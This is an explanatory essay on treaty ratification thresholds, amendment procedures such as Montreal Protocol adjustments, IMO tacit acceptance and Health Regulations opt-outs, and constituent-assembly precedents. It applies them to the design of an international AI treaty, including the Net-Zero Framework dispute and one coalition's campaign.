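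A threshold can instead require a share of the activity that the treaty regulates. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In the official table, China had about 20 per cent of emissions and the United States about 18 per cent. The other countries could reach 55 per cent without them, so the two had no veto, even together. Both joined in September 2016, and the agreement took effect that November, less than a year after its adoption. The threshold only partly explains this speed. Each country also sets its own emissions target under the agreement, so joining commits a country to little.

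The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a similar rule with a smaller margin. It needed 55 parties, including industrial countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had 36 per cent and Russia 17 per cent. Neither could block the protocol alone, but after the United States rejected it in 2001, the remaining industrial countries had only 64 per cent, or 47 per cent without Russia, so Russia had a veto. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Under a share rule, one large state's refusal can therefore give a smaller state a veto, and the smaller state may demand concessions in return for ratifying.

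### A share rule for an AI treaty

Suppose a treaty on advanced AI takes effect once 30 states have ratified it and the ratifying states together have at least 60 per cent of the world's frontier computing power (the chips that train and run the most advanced AI systems). Any state with more than 40 per cent then has a veto, because all the other states together have less than 60 per cent, even if every one of them ratifies. More generally, a rule that requires r per cent gives a veto to any state with more than 100 − r per cent.

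The United States almost certainly has more than 40 per cent today. Lowering the required share would remove its veto, but it would also let the treaty start with less of the technology covered. With invented shares of 70 per cent for a leading state, 15 for its main rival and 15 for everyone else, the choice looks like this:

| Share required | Can the leader block alone? | Can the rival block alone? | Can they block together? | Least computing power covered at the start |
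|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Yes | No | Yes | 70% |
| 30% | No | No | Yes | 30% |
| 15% | No | No | No | 15% |

Even at 60 per cent, the rule would let the leader and 29 small states bring the treaty into force without the rival, so the leader would be bound while the rival was not. The leader would probably refuse to ratify first, which would give the rival a veto in practice. Naming both states in the clause would solve this, since neither would be bound before the other. Giving both a formal veto would do little harm if the treaty would be worthless unless both joined. But each additional state named adds another government and legislature that can stop the whole treaty, as with the 44 states named in the test ban treaty.

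Computing power would also be harder to count than emissions. Companies keep much of the information secret, and negotiators would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the American share or the host country's. Shares can also change fast. If a state with 35 per cent doubled its computing power while everyone else's stayed the same, its share would rise to about 52 per cent, giving it a veto. The Paris Agreement avoided this problem by using emissions figures that countries had reported by the date of adoption. An AI treaty could also fix its table at adoption, but the table might be badly out of date by the time enough states had ratified.

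Ratification thresholds usually apply only to a treaty's entry into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to enter into force, unless it provides otherwise. The Paris Agreement stayed in force when the United States left it in 2020 and again in January 2026. Parties to a treaty limiting AI might want the opposite rule, so that their duties lapse if a leading state withdraws. But that would give the leading state a new veto over whether the treaty continues.

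### Starting before everyone has agreed

Negotiators can let parts of a treaty take effect earlier than others instead of choosing one threshold for the whole treaty. The 1787 Constitution of the United States, for example, took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the thirteen had joined.

Latin American governments tried a more flexible rule in 1967 with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region. Before the treaty took effect, every state in the region had to join and outside powers had to ratify two protocols, but any state could waive these conditions for itself and be bound at once. Cautious states could therefore keep this protection without delaying the others. Most states waived the conditions, and the treaty was in force among them by 1969. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, which kept them formally outside the ban until 1994.

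**Provisional application** of a treaty that is not yet in force can last for decades. Twenty-three states applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948, and it governed much of world trade for 47 years without ever formally entering into force. Provisional application let the American government take part without a vote in Congress on the agreement. The drawback was an exception for existing national laws that conflicted with parts of the agreement, which also lasted for decades.

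A state that applies a treaty provisionally can be held liable for breaking it, even if it never ratifies. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors, in 1994 and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014, arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos for breaking the treaty. Governments that remember the case will probably be more careful about what they agree to apply provisionally. During the test-ban talks, Austria proposed that a simple majority of the ratifying states could apply the treaty provisionally, but the final text does not give them that power.

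**A framework convention followed by protocols** starts with general duties that nearly everyone can accept and leaves the more demanding ones for later treaties. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its parties to little more than doing research and exchanging information. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in production of the chemicals responsible. It took effect in January 1989.

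The same method has worked much less well for climate change. The United States ratified the 1992 framework convention within months, with the Senate's consent, but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. A framework postpones the hard vote, so an opponent can accept the framework and then reject the protocol. If the framework also requires consensus to adopt protocols, as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does, an opponent can block a protocol before it reaches ratification.

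A treaty can impose **duties that tighten as states join**. An AI treaty might require its members to report serious incidents once ten states had ratified, to admit inspectors once twenty had, and to limit their most advanced systems only once thirty states with 60 per cent of computing power had. A holdout with 70 per cent of computing power could block the limits but not the reporting or the inspections. A discouraging precedent is the European Union's 2007 offer to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, or by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable commitments. The EU never formally moved to the higher target.

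### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the text of a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks, but postponed its most disputed part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus or bacterium would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, they would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. The agreement opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopts the annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

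The annex was due at the Assembly in May 2026. In September, negotiators were still discussing basic questions, such as which pathogens the system should cover and what laboratories and databases must do. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found that their positions were moving closer but they had reached no consensus, and some delegations saw no reason to rush. But one of the agreement's original negotiators warned of the dangers of delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). The next round of talks ended on 13 November with the annex still unfinished and a new target of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), so governments still cannot sign the agreement eighteen months after adopting it.

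The Assembly can adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, so no single country has a formal veto. But the system needs both the countries where new diseases appear and the countries where the main manufacturers are, so either group has a practical veto.

The negotiators could have opened the agreement for signature at once and added the annex later, as with a framework convention. Developing countries had good reason to resist this, because they would have taken on duties to monitor and prevent outbreaks before knowing what they would receive, and lost their best means of getting it. Making signature wait for the annex keeps that bargaining power but delays the rest of the agreement, including the parts that nobody disputes any more.

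### When stages help and when they stall

The clearest benefit of staging is that work can start early. The test-ban monitoring network has operated for years without the 44 ratifications the treaty needs, and it would be ready if they came. Building it also forced governments to solve technical problems they could otherwise have cited as reasons to refuse. In 1999, senators could plausibly doubt that anyone could detect cheating, because much of the network did not exist. That argument is considerably weaker now, but ratification is no closer, so better verification was evidently not enough to persuade the Senate.

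Trust can also grow between stages, although the treaty itself may not be the cause. Argentina and Brazil came fully under the Tlatelolco ban in 1994, after military rule had ended in both countries and they had begun to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Because the treaty already existed, they could join when they were ready, which probably saved years of negotiation.

But some states may want only the first stage, because it gives them monitoring data or a say in decisions, while the next stage mostly adds burdens. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had this problem for more than fifty years. States without nuclear weapons had to give up the option of acquiring them as soon as they joined, while the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline and no test of whether they had done enough. The two groups still disagree about whether the nuclear powers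 have kept their promise, and frustration over this helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

States are likely to dispute whether a stage is complete whenever the answer depends on judgement. Baruch's plan for atomic energy would have left the question to a commission in which the Soviet Union was nearly always outvoted. An AI treaty whose limits began "when verification is reliable" would be open to the same dispute, since a state that disliked the limits could always say that verification was unreliable. A date or a number of ratifications is harder to dispute, but it might bring the limits into force before anyone could check compliance.

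Drafters can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what happens if the parties cannot agree. Under Ramaker's compromise, the test ban would have moved to its second stage automatically unless a state asked for a conference, and a third of the ratifying states could not have delayed it just by doing nothing. Under the Pandemic Agreement, nothing starts if the parties disagree. An automatic step puts the burden on the states that want to stop, so a powerful state may refuse to sign a treaty that contains one.

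## Changing a treaty's rules without every party's fresh consent

A treaty can also fail after it enters into force because its rules go out of date. By default, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, and in many countries acceptance takes another vote in the legislature. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea. Two thirds of the parties had to accept each set, and none took effect. It seems the main reason was that too few governments got round to replying.

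Limits on AI would become outdated much faster than rules on lifeboats. Suppose a treaty covers AI systems that take more than 10^26 calculations to train, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a system as capable as one at the original threshold would need only about 1.2 × 10^24 calculations, so the treaty would not cover it. An amendment to lower the threshold might still be waiting for ratifications.

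Under some treaties, states avoid the wait by consenting in advance. A state that joins agrees that certain later changes will bind it, either automatically or unless it objects in time. Legally, the state has still consented to these changes, but it did so once, before knowing what they would be.

### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has the strongest procedure of this kind. The parties can "adjust" the size and timing of cuts in any chemical the protocol already covers:

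1. A party proposes an adjustment, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the parties meet.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
3. Six months after the official notice of the decision, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. A party that cannot accept it has to leave the protocol.

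The protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals depleting the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In London in June 1990, the parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. The London adjustments took effect in March 1991. The parties also added new chemicals to the protocol at the London meeting, but this required an ordinary amendment, which took effect in August 1992 and only for the states that had ratified it.

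The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows how a large country would react to being outvoted. The possibility of a vote may have made some parties more flexible, but substitutes for CFCs were also becoming available, and the substitutes' manufacturers stood to gain from a faster phase-out.

An adjustment that binds a state internationally may also have little force in its own courts. In 2006, a US appeals court refused to enforce a decision by a treaty's parties on exemptions for a pesticide. The court said that treating such decisions as American law would raise serious constitutional problems, because Congress would have given lawmaking power to an international body.

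### Tacit acceptance in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, responded to its failed amendments by counting a party's silence as acceptance rather than refusal. Its main pollution treaty, MARPOL, has used this method, called tacit acceptance, for technical rules since the 1970s. Two thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment, which then takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline.

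IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026) records a recent example. In spring 2026, the committee adopted amendments that, among other things, tighten air pollution limits in the North-East Atlantic. They will count as accepted on 1 March 2027 unless a third of the parties, or parties whose combined fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage, object before then. If accepted, they will enter into force six months later. Russia reserved its position on the Atlantic zone and the United States on a rule about access to fuel data, but neither can stop the amendments alone.

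A party that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it, but its ships must still follow the new rule when they call at the ports of countries that accepted it. This is because MARPOL requires its parties to treat the ships of states that are not bound no better than their own.

MARPOL also has an older procedure, explicit acceptance, which counts a party's silence as non-acceptance. Two thirds of the parties, with half of world tonnage, must notify the IMO in writing that they accept the amendment, according to *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, Liberia's ship registry. By the account on the IMO's website, most amendments adopted this way "never entered into force".

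### Opting out of the Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations set out how countries report and respond to dangerous disease outbreaks. The WHO's assembly can amend them by a simple majority. The director-general then notifies every party, and each has ten months to reject the amendments or enter a reservation. Two months after that deadline, the amendments bind every party that has not rejected them. A rejection exempts only the state that makes it, whereas at the IMO enough objections stop an amendment for all parties.

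In June 2024, the assembly adopted by consensus amendments that created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty. Several other governments, including Italy's, also opted out. The amendments took effect for the rest that September, while the United States remained bound by the earlier version.

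The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, is still not open for signature. The opt-out rule got a result within sixteen months and gave no country a veto, but it left one of the world's most important sources of disease research outside the new rules.

The same opinions can lead to very different results under different procedures. The table shows how many parties a change would bind in a treaty with 100 parties. It assumes that every opponent opts out where it can, that the opponents have less than half of the tonnage, and that they are spread evenly between rich and poor countries.

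| Procedure | 60 in favour, 20 against, 20 silent | 60 in favour, 40 against |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment, if all 60 ratify | 60 | 60 |
| Montreal adjustment | 100 | None |
| Tacit acceptance at the IMO | 80 | None |
| Explicit acceptance at the IMO | None | None |
| Health Regulations | 80 | 60 |

### The vote on the Net-Zero Framework

The Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships, would use tacit acceptance for something much more contentious than engine settings. It would limit a ship's emissions per unit of energy used. Ships over the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries. The IMO's committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, well over two thirds of those voting (gCaptain, *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*). However, *The what,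 why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, points out that many states abstained and that the United States was absent.

The United States then campaigned to stop the framework's formal adoption, planned for October. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues (2025) called the framework a global carbon tax in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. On 10 October, four days before the session opened, the State Department threatened to retaliate against countries that voted for the framework, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *State Department Blocks Global Carbon Tax from International Maritime Organization*. TerraDaily reported that the threats included visa restrictions, limits on access to American ports, commercial penalties and sanctions on officials.

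At the session, the United States also asked the committee to switch to explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that the Americans called tacit acceptance a way to "stifle debate on this unprecedented proposal". Supporters replied that nobody had questioned the procedure before that day. Most countries that spoke wanted to keep it, but China, which had backed the framework the day before, seemed to favour the change.

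The dispute mattered because the draft contained fixed dates. Under tacit acceptance, the rules could have entered into force late in 2027, and no sooner than sixteen months after adoption. BIMCO warned that under explicit acceptance they might take effect much later or never, and that some duties might already be out of date by then. Explicit acceptance would also have exposed governments to more American pressure, because dozens of them would have had to send a letter of acceptance, and the United States could have punished them for it. Under tacit acceptance, a government that supports an amendment only has to stay silent after the vote.

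The committee never voted on the procedure or the framework. On the last day, Brazil asked for a vote on adoption, and Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion takes priority, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, an account by the campaign group Seas At Risk. The motion to adjourn passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

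Adoption needed a two-thirds majority, so the opponents could probably have blocked it with far fewer than 57 votes. *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, by the engineering firm Herbert, put the opposition close to the one third needed to block adoption. But the adjournment needed only a simple majority, and it let undecided governments avoid both the American penalties and a vote against climate policy. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*.

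### What happened in 2026

The committee discussed the framework again in the spring of 2026, and both sides said they wanted a broader consensus. Supporters insisted on tacit acceptance, while the United States wanted explicit acceptance for any agreement on emissions. Other states said a fund would need its own treaty. The IMO planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December.

In November, Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, said the framework "cannot be adopted, will never be enforced". Her conditions for an alternative included voluntary compliance and no IMO fund, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026) reports that she told the Financial Times she had warned the countries with the largest ship registries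 of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan.

The adjourned session did not resume. The regular committee met until 4 December instead and agreed on a three-page outline for a new text. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the framework's two tiers of emissions targets with a single tier that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It also lets companies meet their targets by investing in cleaner shipping projects, possibly at a profit, rather than paying into the fund. The rules would enter into force in 2029, with compliance starting in 2030.

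Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a reasonable concern, because the rules would depend on many governments to inspect ships and certify fuels. But it is also the usual argument for consensus, made here even though the IMO's treaty allows a two-thirds vote.

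The committee will meet for a day in April 2027, and adoption could follow that October, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Tonga fears that the outline only delays "the major fights til the next session".

### Whether threats can recreate a veto

The United States had no formal veto over the framework and little practical veto, since few of the world's merchant ships fly its flag and the rules could have worked without them. It could have opted out, which would have exempted American ships in American waters. But most American trade travels on foreign ships, and DiBella said the framework's effect on American cargo was her main concern. To protect that cargo, the United States had to stop other countries from adopting the rules, so it threatened those countries.

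It is hard to say how much the threats achieved. A readout by University College London, republished in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, treats American and Saudi pressure as central but not as the full explanation. Many developing countries worried about the price of food and other imports, and the draft left open who would receive the fund's money. Seas At Risk notes that some governments voted for the delay without opposing the framework. Still, the delay would have failed if five of the 57 governments that supported it had voted the other way, so the pressure could have affected the outcome by changing only a few votes.

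Even if the framework's supporters had won the adoption vote, the United States would then have had ten months to collect objections. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of world tonnage, so the United States could have reached the 50 per cent needed to stop the amendment by persuading those three and a few others. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that supporters worried about winning without enough authority and noted the risk of later objections. A tonnage rule protects the countries that matter most to an industry, but an opponent can also use it to work out which governments to threaten.

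A veto by threats is weaker than a formal one in some ways. The United States needed dozens of other governments to vote with it and had to repeat its threats the next year, and a later president might drop them. The threats also could not stop the European Union from charging ships for their emissions under its own law, which it has done since 2024. But only a very powerful country could have made threats credible enough to delay the framework, so majority procedures remove the vetoes of small states more reliably than those of great powers.

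### What an AI treaty could leave to these procedures

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the numbers for chemicals already on its list without an ordinary amendment, but they need one to add a chemical. An AI treaty could usefully make a similar distinction, allowing changes to computing thresholds, lists of controlled equipment and test methods without an amendment but requiring one for other changes.

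**Computing thresholds** are the easiest to limit in advance. The treaty could let two thirds of the parties lower the threshold by at most half each year, and never below a fixed minimum. Before joining, a government could then work out the strictest rule it might ever face. But a cautious limit might not let the threshold fall fast enough to keep up with the technology. In the earlier example, four yearly halvings would lower the threshold from 10^26 to 6.25 × 10^24, but it would still be about five times too high to cover systems as capable as those the original threshold was meant to cover.

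The leading AI states might also insist that the majority include each of them. Each would then have a veto over every adjustment, but the procedure could still be worth having, because adjustments would not have to wait several years for a hundred legislatures to approve them. Even sixteen months, the usual minimum at the IMO, is a long time for AI. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, it falls by a factor of more than four in sixteen months.

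**Lists of controlled equipment** have a good precedent in arms control. In November 2019, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. They used a simplified procedure for technical changes, so the addition bound every party in June 2020 without new ratifications. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, joined the consensus after the parties also accepted a Russian proposal.

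Equipment for making AI chips would be a harder case, because a handful of companies make the most advanced machines and adding an item to the list could cost one country billions. But requiring consensus lets a single country block updates. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group of 42 states that coordinates export controls, Russia has blocked many updates since 2022, and some members have adopted new controls separately.

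**Test methods** can decide who has to pay, although they look the most technical. The IMO's climate rules depend on estimates of the emissions from each fuel, including emissions from producing it. IMO's report shows that governments and campaigners disputed the figures for liquefied natural gas. The Solomon Islands proposed a higher estimate for the methane that escapes unburned from one type of engine, after measurements averaged 6 per cent, compared with the standard assumption of 3.5 per cent. Saudi Arabia wanted suppliers of any fuel to be able to use their own verified figures. A test of whether an AI system is dangerous would matter just as much to its developer. An expert body could update the test's questions and software, but the parties should probably keep control of the score that triggers a duty.

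Tacit acceptance is poorly suited to new payments, wider inspections and bans on new activities. The United Arab Emirates, for example, argued that the Net-Zero Framework's fund needed a separate agreement, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could include a fund if its parties chose to. An AI treaty could avoid some of these disputes by listing exactly which provisions can be changed by tacit acceptance.

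Such a list would also help to answer the objection that states will not join a treaty if they cannot foresee what it will require of them. President Reagan raised this objection to the seabed mining rules of 1982, which a three-quarters majority could have changed for everyone. An opt-out would reassure a reluctant state, but if a leading AI power used it, that power's rivals would be bound by a stricter limit than it was. The rivals might then demand a rule that cancels the change for everyone if any leading power objects, which would bring back the veto.

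Even so, every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, whose adjustments allow no opt-out. The US Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to none. The protocol then covered eight chemicals, so senators could see that an adjustment could at most require the country to give up all eight.

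## The constituent assembly: the 1787 model and its proposed use for AI

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can outvote one another only because each first joined a treaty that allows it. Some campaigners for an AI treaty want a majority to write the treaty itself. They propose a constituent assembly, a meeting that drafts the founding charter of a new political body under its own rules for voting and ratification. Their model is the 1787 convention that wrote the United States Constitution. The Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation, which could be amended only with the consent of all thirteen states.

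### How the American states escaped a unanimity rule

The Articles of Confederation, in force from 1781, joined the states in something closer to an alliance than a country. Article XIII required Congress to agree to any change and "the legislatures of every state" to confirm it (reprinted in Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, 2024). Congress had no power to tax, so in 1781 it asked for a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island's refusal the next year defeated the plan. A second attempt failed because New York would not accept its terms.

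In January 1786, Virginia invited all thirteen states to a meeting on trade in Annapolis that September. Delegates from only five attended, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Annapolis Convention of 1786*. Four other states had appointed delegates who did not arrive in time, and the remaining four, including the host state, Maryland, had appointed none. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Proceedings and Report of the Commissioners at Annapolis, Md., 11–14 September 1786* (2024) lists the twelve men present, including Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. They were too few to settle anything about trade, so they recommended a convention with a broader mandate, to meet in Philadelphia the following May.

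By then, indebted farmers in Massachusetts were in armed revolt, later known as Shays's Rebellion. Congress could do little to help the state suppress it, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The Annapolis Convention Resolution, Sept., 1786* lists this as one reason the call for reform gained support.

Congress endorsed the Philadelphia convention in February 1787 but limited it to revising the Articles, as Lawson notes in *From Annapolis to Philadelphia (1786–1787)*. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead. Each state delegation had one vote, and a simple majority decided. Rhode Island sent no delegates. Under Article VII, ratification by nine states was enough to establish the constitution "between the States so ratifying the Same".

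The nine-state rule took away each state's veto over the others. The delegates also asked for ratification by specially elected conventions, which bypassed the state legislatures that stood to lose power. Madison admitted in *The Federalist* that the nine-state rule departed from the requirement of unanimity. He thought it absurd to leave the fate of twelve states to "the perverseness or corruption of a thirteenth", and pointed out that Rhode Island had about a sixtieth of the country's people. Congress could have objected that the convention had ignored its instructions, but it sent the text to the states without comment.

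### The states that joined late

In June 1788, New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify. Virginia and New York were still undecided, and a union without them would have been very weak. Virginia had about a fifth of the population, and New York lay between New England and the rest. Both therefore had a practical veto despite the nine-state rule. Virginia ratified four days after New Hampshire, and New York followed in July by 30 votes to 27.

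That August, North Carolina's convention declined to ratify without a bill of rights. The new government began work without the state in the spring of 1789. Congress sent the states amendments on rights in September, and North Carolina ratified in November.

Rhode Island took longer. Its voters had rejected the constitution by more than ten to one in March 1788, in a referendum that many supporters boycotted. The new Congress at first gave the state's ships temporary exemptions from the charges on foreign vessels, but in May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to ban trade with Rhode Island and demand money it owed. Providence, the main port, threatened to secede from the state. The House of Representatives had not yet voted on the bill when Rhode Island's convention ratified the constitution on 29 May, by 34 votes to 32.

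The federal government never claimed that the constitution bound Rhode Island before that date. But it could make staying out very expensive, because Rhode Island was tiny, depended on trade and bordered only the United States by land. Even so, the vote to ratify would have tied if one delegate had changed sides.

### Switzerland in 1848

The Swiss cantons replaced their own loose alliance two generations later. The 1815 treaty that joined the 22 cantons had no clause on amendment. In November 1847, the liberal majority defeated an alliance of seven Catholic cantons in a civil war that lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people. A committee of the Diet, the assembly of cantonal envoys, then drafted a federal constitution in about seven weeks. The defeated cantons had no choice about the change.

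Austria, France and Prussia warned in January 1848 that the old treaty could change only with every canton's consent. Within weeks, revolutions in Paris, Vienna and Berlin drew their attention away. Fifteen and a half cantons accepted the constitution and six and a half rejected it (half-cantons counted as halves). In September, the Diet declared it in force for all 22 cantons.

A Swiss canton that voted no was bound anyway, whereas an American state that refused stayed outside the union until it ratified. The Swiss majority could impose the constitution because its army had just beaten most of the cantons that objected.

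### The proposal for AI

The main advocate of this model for AI is Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian activist who founded the Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit in Geneva. The association had worked on secure computing before it launched the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative in March 2023. The initiative aimed to bring states together to found a global organisation for AI.

Guerreschi (2023), in *Towards an open transnational constitutional convention for AI and digital communications*, presented the idea as one that Sam Altman of OpenAI had already called for. Altman had mentioned the 1787 convention in a March 2023 interview, but he was describing how the public might agree on the rules an AI system should follow, not a treaty between governments.

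The details of the plan changed from one document to the next. *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, a 2024 essay by Guerreschi and Savio, suggested that as few as seven varied states could design the process and gradually attract dozens more. An assembly would then write a charter, which would become binding once 65 per cent of the participating states had ratified it. The essay gives 65 per cent as the American rule, although the US Constitution required nine of thirteen states, or 69 per cent. The United States and China could join at any point, on equal terms or with somewhat more voting power.

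A fact sheet from the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative added that the organisers would set a date for the assembly only when more than 50 states had joined, together representing at least half of the world's population and half of its GDP. Each state's votes would at first depend on its population and GDP, partly because states differ so much in power and partly because three billion people cannot read or have no internet access.

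The GDP condition would be hard to meet if both the United States and China stayed away. The United States produces about 26 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and China about 17 per cent. Without them, the initiative would need countries producing nearly nine-tenths of the remaining output, which means almost every large economy in Europe and Asia. The two countries would have no formal veto over the assembly, but together they could probably stop it from meeting by not joining.

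In *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, Guerreschi accepted that the approval of all five permanent members of the Security Council might be essential, but wanted it to be "the end goal and not the starting-point". He blamed the veto for the failure of the Baruch Plan, although the veto was probably not the main cause.

Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* proposed a shared AI laboratory, costing at least $15 billion, to give other states a reason to join early. The first seven to join would also receive temporary economic and political advantages. Members would therefore benefit even if the United States and China never joined. But several American technology companies each spend a multiple of that sum on data centres every year, so the laboratory would probably have struggled to keep up with them.

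### The change of course

In July 2024, the association brought together a wider group, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI (Guerreschi, *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*). At first, the coalition kept the assembly at the centre of its plans. In January 2025, Guerreschi argued in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025) that nobody could rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, because outsiders could not judge how private talks were going and other states would refuse to obey very strict bans they had not helped write.

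By the end of that year, the coalition was trying to persuade those two governments to lead. On the funding site Manifund, it describes "a major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion" (Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI). It now focuses on about a dozen people who might influence President Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, Altman and Pope Leo XIV.

Guerreschi's *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty*, posted in early 2026, argues that even a perfect treaty signed by a hundred nations would not matter without the United States and China, and that neither Trump nor Xi Jinping was likely to join a treaty that others led. Xi had already called for global governance of AI, so Guerreschi focused on persuading Trump. He also thought there was very little time before someone built a superintelligence.

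This view of who can stop an AI treaty is more realistic, but it gives up most of what made the assembly distinctive. The coalition still advertises a better way of making treaties than the one that failed in 1946, but small and medium-sized states no longer start the process. His own objection from January 2025 also still applies. If two governments write the rules, the other 191 UN members have less reason to accept inspections under them.

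It is also unclear whether the United States and China would agree. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, judges that their first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie argues that Washington should again refuse to trade advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments, which would rule out one of the most obvious bargains.

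One reader of Guerreschi's post argued that a president who has rejected treaties will most likely keep rejecting them, and that companies opposed to regulation could offer him far more than the coalition could. Another liked the plan but wondered whether the team was well connected enough. Guerreschi replied that he had expected 15 to 20 contacts from a tour of San Francisco and Washington in October 2025 and had made more than 85.

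Nearly all the information about the group's support comes from the group itself. In 2024, it reported meetings with several interested states, mostly in Africa and Europe, and formal interest from a regional organisation's mission to the UN. It hoped that three to seven states would join by the end of that year, but it has not named any that did. It has ten member organisations, including PauseAI and a working group of the World Federalist Movement, and more than 40 advisers.

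The coalition runs on about $7,500 a month. Its Manifund page lists $70,000 in total funding, including $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. A mid-2026 update there mentions a further $45,000 from that fund, which expected to distribute about $64 million in its main round that year. In autumn 2026, the coalition was asking for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days. It had held its first round table in Washington in September and claimed "working channels" to four of the twelve people it most wanted to reach.

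### How far the comparison with 1787 holds

A government could take up the proposal for a constituent assembly on AI now, and a shortage of money is not a reason to reject it. The comparison with 1787 has more fundamental problems.

The American states shared institutions before they wrote the constitution. They had fought a war together and owed debts in common, and their Congress could approve the convention and circulate its text. The Swiss cantons likewise already had a Diet. An AI assembly could use the UN's meeting rooms, but the United States opposes giving any global body control over AI. The Annapolis convention is also a poor precedent for starting small. Guerreschi describes it as two states convening three more, but Virginia had invited all thirteen, and the five that came belonged to an existing union and were asking its other members to attend another meeting. Seven countries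 starting an AI assembly would be asking countries that share no such union to join a new body.

The states also faced much the same dangers in 1787, including unpaid debts, unrest, and British and Spanish forces on their borders. Governments today fear different things about AI. A system that escaped human control would threaten everyone, and that fear could support a common charter. But smaller countries also worry that AI will make the United States or China overwhelmingly powerful, while those two worry mainly about each other. The assembly was meant to prevent such a concentration of power, so it would have asked the leading countries to help reduce their own lead.

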